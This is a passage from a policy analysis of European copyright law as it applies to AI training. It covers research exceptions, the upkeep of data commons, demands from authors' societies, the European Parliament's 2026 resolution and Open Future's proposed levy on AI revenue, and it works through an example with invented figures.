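By then Centrum Cyfrowe was already studying how common such problems were. Its *Research Exceptions Study* was due to start in June 2023 and deliver a final report in March 2024. The report, *Barriers to Research*, came out in June 2026. It compares the law in the 27 EU member states and the United Kingdom, and draws on interviews with researchers from 11 countries.

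Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright and Scientific Research in Europe* explains the index they built to compare the laws. The index covers ten copyright exceptions. The four central ones are the general exception for scientific research and its counterparts for two kinds of database right and for neighbouring rights, such as those of performers. The other six, which include quotation, private copying, and text and data mining for research, count for less. The index scores each exception on eleven parameters, including who may use it, for what purpose, whether users must pay, and whether a contract can override it. A higher score means a more restrictive law.

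According to COMMUNIA, member states scored on average more than twice as high as the EU baseline, and all of them are stricter than EU law requires. Centrum Cyfrowe, on its own page about the report, says "most" are. For the study, legal experts from 21 countries also assessed ten scenarios from researchers' work, such as sharing material with a collaborator. They judged the activity legal, or probably legal, almost exactly as often as they judged that it was not. In the interviews, researchers reported little training in copyright, and some admitted putting scientific progress ahead of strict compliance.

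The index is good evidence that national laws differ, and it shows where. The "more than twice" figure is much less reliable, because it depends on which restrictions the index includes. If the EU baseline scores 10 points and a country scores 20, adding one more restriction worth 5 points to both would lower the ratio from 2 to about 1.7 without any change in the law. The scoring also involves value judgements. It counts a duty to pay or name authors as a restriction, though an author may consider that a fair condition. Knowledge Rights 21, a programme that campaigns for wider access and that Centrum Cyfrowe belongs to, supported the research. The money came from Arcadia, a charitable fund that also backed Open Future.

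An index of legal texts also can't be used to measure how many projects copyright has stopped. Its relevance to AI training is limited, since mining is only one of the ten exceptions and has a lower weight. The experts' split is also hard to interpret because it may reflect differences between national laws, even if each law is clear. However, *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, a separate legal analysis, supports the broader finding that Europe's research exceptions are fragmented and too restrictive.

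In the short term, the report recommends that each member state drop restrictions that EU law does not require and recognise research uses that are lawful in another member state. In the longer term, it proposes one mandatory research exception for the whole EU, which contracts could not override. This exception would make a shared training collection much easier to set up.

### Enforcement, size and upkeep

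Once somebody has copied a dataset, its operator has little control over it. MegaFace's distributors withdrew it, but copies and derivatives remained a problem, according to the 2023 study. Requiring people to sign an access agreement helps only if they respect it. Share-alike licences require those who adapt a work to release the result on the same terms, but Tarkowski doubts that such terms still bind once training has turned works into a model's parameters. He suggests that bodies similar to collective management organisations could bring claims on behalf of contributors, but these bodies would still have to find out who had used the data.

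Findata's arrangement is safer because the records stay where they are. Data Labs might do something similar for training, since they would be located beside public computers, but a model taken out of the lab could still have memorised some of the data. This kind of control is not possible for material already on the open web.

Open collections are also small. YFCC100M has roughly 100 million photographs, about one-sixtieth the size of LAION-5B. The BigScience project brought together over 1,000 experts for a year and assembled 1.6 terabytes of text in dozens of languages to train a model called BLOOM. The main reason the project could not add more languages was that it lacked people fluent in them. Tarkowski concedes that developers who rely on open collections are at a disadvantage, that few schemes for data commons have been tried in practice, and that even fewer have grown.

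The amount of data matters less for specialised models. A few thousand hours of speech can make a real difference for a language with hardly any recordings, and libraries hold a lot of material that no company has scanned. But Tarkowski and Sieker also want European public models at or near the frontier. Those would probably also need text from the open web, and so would depend on the text and data mining exceptions.

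Upkeep may be the hardest of the problems. Keller and Singh say that museums and libraries digitise their collections with short-term grants, then cannot afford to store them and provide access. Some have accepted storage from companies in return for preferential or exclusive access. Keller and Singh want money from the EU's 2028–2034 budget instead, and they would let the operator charge for bulk commercial delivery while individual items stay free. The Wikimedia Foundation already does this with Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service for companies that use Wikipedia's content heavily.

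Such fees can raise only limited income, because customers are paying mostly for convenience. A company can often crawl the same pages for free, and a library has no rights to reserve in a book whose copyright has expired. Tarkowski accepts that the commons needs another source of income, and Open Future's plan for a levy on AI companies includes a fund for libraries, archives and open knowledge projects.

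## Who should be paid for training, and how

Open Future first proposed a levy on AI companies to help maintain the commons. By November 2026, it had expanded the proposal to pay creators as well, who in exchange would no longer be able to opt out anything free to view online. Most organised rightsholders want developers to ask permission first and then pay a negotiated price.

### Consent, payment and transparency

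The president of ECSA (2026), an alliance of European composers and songwriters, summed up what the alliance wants as "consent, transparency, and remuneration". GESAC (2026), a group of 32 authors' societies with more than 1.2 million creators, gave the reasoning in a submission to the European Commission that June. It says the big AI services use protected works on a massive scale and refuse to cooperate with the owners. Owners can sue, but they must prove that a developer used their works, and the developer holds the evidence.

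GESAC therefore wants to reverse the burden of proof. If a developer neither cooperates with the societies nor discloses its sources in detail, a court would presume that it had used their works unless the developer showed otherwise. Developers would then have a reason to buy licences, and a society could sell one licence covering many creators. GESAC opposes a central EU registry of opt-outs, which it thinks would add complexity and delay compliance.

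The societies also fear competition from what the models produce. GESAC cites a study that the consultancy Goldmedia did for GEMA and SACEM, two societies that would collect licence fees. It forecast that music creators in Germany and France could lose 27 per cent of their revenue by 2028. A fee for training would not prevent such a loss, because broadcasters could still play AI-generated songs to save on royalties. GESAC therefore wants payment for AI output too, from the AI services and from the broadcasters, platforms and venues that use it, even when nobody can recognise a particular work in it. That would extend copyright well beyond its usual scope, since anyone is normally free to imitate a style or genre.

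On 10 March 2026 the European Parliament backed much of this programme by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. Its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), asks the Commission for voluntary collective licences in each sector and a new legal framework for licensing. Developers would have to list every protected work they used or face the presumption that GESAC wants. EU copyright law would apply to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. Owners could still refuse a licence or set their own price.

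Axel Voss, the German member who drafted Parliament's resolution, had proposed a simpler scheme, an interim fee of 5 to 7 per cent of generative AI companies' global revenue in 2025, according to Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025). The adopted text instead opposes any global licence that would allow training in exchange for a flat-rate payment.

Creative workers' views are more mixed than these campaigns suggest. Centrum Cyfrowe's *CRE-AI-TIVE. Creatives in the Age of AI* (2025) covers architecture, design, fashion, music and video games in Poland, and draws on 23 in-depth interviews and an online survey. It found that 86 per cent of creators already used AI tools, mainly to work faster. Many were also seriously worried about developers training models on their work without permission, and about the loss of entry-level jobs. The foundation's summary omits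 the number of respondents and how the team recruited them. People interested in AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, so the 86 per cent figure is a poor guide to AI use among Polish creative workers in general.

The report calls on technology companies to disclose their training datasets and on lawmakers to require labels on AI-generated content. Centrum Cyfrowe's position on disclosure is close to that of the authors' societies, even though it defends an exception that many of them want to narrow.

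### What licences can reach

Keller thinks Parliament has misunderstood why so few licences exist. Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* (2026), which Keller published on the day of the vote, points out that rightsholders are already free to negotiate collectively with developers. Developers have little reason to pay, because training on publicly available content carries limited legal risk. The deals they do sign are between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders. Small developers can't afford many such deals, and individual illustrators have no bargaining power.

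Much of the training material also has no rightsholder selling licenses. Nobody owns the rights to a novel whose copyright has expired, and Wikipedia's contributors have already given their permission.

GESAC accepts part of this diagnosis. It complains that the few existing licences are concentrated among major rightsholders and global AI companies, and that European authors and composers get nothing from them. But it concludes that the law should make unlicensed training riskier. Keller concedes that greater transparency could change developers' calculations. Stronger enforcement might well lead them to negotiate with a music society, whose members would then get a share. But it would do nothing for libraries and little for people who post drawings online and belong to no society.

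Whether licensing is enough depends on what the payment is for. If it is meant to protect the incomes of professional musicians, licensing through collecting societies could reach many of them. Keller concedes in *Who Pays for the Commons* (2026) that copyright licensing may suit music and audiovisual work better than a levy. If the payment is meant to sustain everything that models learn from, licensing leaves most of it out.

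GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, shows another weakness of licensing, which is that consent alone doesn't produce income. Its developers used news archives with the publishers' agreement and promised them 50 per cent of the model's licence revenue, with nothing upfront. *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a Kluwer Copyright Blog post that argues for a levy, says the model does badly on benchmarks and may earn almost nothing to share. The Dutch authors' union says it is also unclear whether the journalists who wrote the articles will get any of the money. GPT-NL is only one model, though, and a richer developer with the same data might have done better.

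### How Open Future's levy changed

Open Future's February 2024 letter to the Polish culture ministry treated pay for creators and support for the commons separately. It pointed creators seeking payment to opt-outs and collective licences. It also proposed a charge on the revenues of generative AI providers to account for the many publicly available works whose owners saw no need to opt out. The money would go into a public fund for the commons, which could support artists as well as digital libraries and projects like Wikipedia. The letter said the fund was not meant to pay individuals for the use of their work. One model for the fund was the Polish Film Institute, which supports Polish cinema with payments collected from the film sector.

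In *Beyond AI and copyright*, Keller (2025) broadened the levy's purpose. He warned that a few companies were gaining control over access to knowledge, and that the institutions and businesses that produce information were losing their economic base. The levy would apply to commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. Creators and rightsholders were now among the main recipients, alongside public service media, heritage institutions, open content platforms and public AI. But Keller still preferred collective funding to individual payment, because most training material cannot be reliably traced to a particular creator.

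An AI company took up the idea in March 2026, when Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, called for a revenue-based levy on companies selling AI models in Europe (AFP, 2026). Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, described a split among rightsholders, with SACEM cautiously welcoming the proposal and producers wanting voluntary licences.

Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026, proposed making the levy part of copyright law. Creators and other rightsholders would have a remuneration claim, a legal right to be paid for a use they cannot forbid. In return, developers could train on publicly available content regardless of individual opt-outs, which in 2024 were supposed to be how creators got paid. Open Future's outline does not list public AI, which Keller had wanted the levy to help fund, among the beneficiaries.

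Open Future favours the exchange because the Commission wants both better pay for creators and easier access to data for developers. Stricter opt-outs would improve creators' pay but make data harder to access, and a broader exception without payment would do the reverse.

### How the 2026 mechanism would work

A company would have to pay if it commercially supplied access on the EU market to a model trained on publicly available content. It would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from model access into a single EU fund. This would apply wherever the company was based or had trained the model, so it could not avoid paying by training abroad.

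Creators could not waive their claim, and only collective management organisations could exercise it. The ban on waivers would prevent a publisher from taking the claim away through a buy-out contract, in which a creator hands over the rights to a work for a single payment.

Research would be exempt, and so would developing a model and releasing it under an open-source licence. The duty to pay would apply to an open model only when somebody supplied it commercially.

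The scheme would not cover content behind a paywall or another access control, which developers would still need to license. It would also not cover retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches a web page to answer a question. A publisher could therefore still negotiate over the use of today's news in answers, even if its older free articles had been used to train the model.

Most of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders through collective management organisations, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest, a fixed share, would go to what Open Future calls the stewards of public content: libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media.

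The company's figures, the rate and the shares in this example are all invented. An American company earns €10 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion in the EU. Of that EU revenue, €1.6 billion comes from chatbot subscriptions and from firms that pay to use its model. The other €400 million comes from consulting and does not count.

- At a rate of 3 per cent, the company owes €48 million.
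- If 70 per cent of the fund goes to creators and rightsholders, they get €33.6 million and the stewards get €14.4 million.
- If half of the creators' and rightsholders' part is reserved for authors and performers, they get at least €16.8 million.

That last sum would come to €14 each if it were split equally among the 1.2 million creators whom GESAC represents. Other companies would pay in too, but many other people would have a claim. By comparison, the range in Voss's draft started at 5 per cent of global revenue, which would have cost this company €500 million.

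A university that released an open-source model would owe nothing. If a hosting firm then sold access to that model and earned €20 million from it in the EU, the firm would owe €600,000.

The outline does not give a rate, and Open Future has not settled the size of the shares, where to draw the line for open models, or how to measure "deemed model access". That term presumably covers companies that build a model into their own product, such as an ad-funded search engine, and never sell access separately. If the levy did not cover them, some of the largest developers could pay very little.

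Open Future consulted Mistral and Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image generators, while preparing the proposal, and says it alone is responsible for the content. Both companies would gain from training without opt-outs, and their American competitors would pay the same rate on EU sales. Support from AI developers is little evidence of whether creators would find the exchange fair, though the companies' interest doesn't make the plan wrong.

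### The right to refuse

Some creators do not want their work used for training, whatever they are paid. An illustrator who feels this way can opt out today, at least in law. Under the levy, the illustrator would have to put their portfolio behind an access control, where new clients could not easily find it. This conflicts with Parliament's demand that developers respect a refusal. The levy, a percentage of revenue, differs slightly from the flat-rate payment that Parliament rejected, but owners would still be unable to negotiate a price.

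The Kluwer post defends the exchange by arguing that a licence covers only the developers who agree to one. Owners would give up the right to refuse individual developers and get a share of every developer's revenue. That is a good bargain for owners whose opt-outs developers miss or ignore, and so far few individual creators have used opt-outs. The bargain gets worse as opt-outs improve, and the largest developers had promised to honour a common opt-out signal only eleven days before Open Future published its plan.

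Rightsholders have generally opposed levies, according to the same post. A letter about a similar idea in Australia suggests why. In October 2026, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations wrote to the Australian prime minister about reports that ministers might shield developers from copyright claims in exchange for donations to a fund or a set number of deals. They argued that this would let developers take content without permission, lower the price owners could negotiate and destroy the growing market in voluntary licences. Open Future's payment would be compulsory and tied to revenue, which addresses part of the complaint about price but not the complaint about permission.

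### Paywalls and the division of the money

Paywalled content would stay outside the scheme, so owners who could earn more from licences than from the levy's fund would have an incentive to close their sites. Some are already doing so. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons*, report a measurable fall in the amount of information openly available online, and say that owners are most likely to hold back the most valuable content. Putting up a paywall is fairly easy for a newspaper with subscribers but not for a photographer who needs to be seen, so large rightsholders would keep much of their bargaining power while small ones would depend on the fund.

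The levy might also keep some sites open, since it would pay owners who currently get nothing from training. Nobody can tell yet which effect would be stronger, because that depends on the rate and the shares.

Dividing the money fairly would also be difficult. A radio station can list the songs it played, but there is no such record for the billions of pictures in an image generator's training data. Kaptur's *The Licensing Mirage* argues that collecting societies would instead have to estimate each creator's share of the market. Such estimates tend to favour people who already sell well. A levy shares this problem with any collective licence that charges one fee for a whole repertoire. *The Licensing Mirage* also says that collecting societies commonly keep 15 to 30 per cent in management fees.

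The guaranteed share for authors and performers is an advantage over ordinary licensing. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports on research warning that licence fees go to rightsholders and may never reach the people who made the works. But the larger part of Open Future's fund would still go through organisations that, as Keller wrote earlier in 2026, exist to pay professional rightsholders. Keller thought a levy paid out only through them would leave the commons with nothing. The stewards' share would prevent that, though amateurs who write or draw for the open web might still get no direct payment.

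Creative Commons wants payment for training to be separate from copyright. In *Key Issues* (2026), its list of points for the Commission's consultation, it asks for a general fund for the open information ecosystem, with a "levy, no remuneration right". This is close to what Open Future proposed in 2024. The list does not explain the preference, but a remuneration right would entitle owners to charge for training on public works, which supporters of the public domain have reason to resist. Creative Commons also wants a standard and an EU registry for opt-outs, whereas Open Future would end opt-outs for training on public content.

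The education writer Stephen Downes objects to earmarking the money at all. He argues that if companies profit from common wealth, governments should tax them in the ordinary way and let elected representatives decide how to spend the proceeds. A dedicated fund would give libraries and authors a more predictable income, but it would also fix today's list of recipients in law.

### Centrum Cyfrowe and the Commission's consultation

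The levy is Open Future's proposal, and Centrum Cyfrowe doesn't necessarily support it. The two organisations published a joint study in June 2026, *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union*. Its recommendations, which could go ahead without a levy, aim to secure the legal basis for training open-source models, let research institutions share data and protect the results of open science.

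The two organisations may also differ on disclosure. Centrum Cyfrowe wants companies to disclose their training datasets. Open Future has argued that a levy would make itemised reports to rightsholders unnecessary, because every company selling a generative AI model would pay anyway. It still supports transparency for public accountability. But an author would need an itemised report to find out whether a model was trained on a particular book.

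The European Commission has not chosen between licensing and a levy. In its reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promised to explore new measures to help the parties conclude licences and said it was finishing a study of an opt-out registry. It was also preparing its review of the 2019 directive.

On 29 September the European Commission opened a consultation on copyright and AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026). Responses were due by 3 November. Open Future contributed its paper, which offered the Commission a basis for discussion but no draft legislation.
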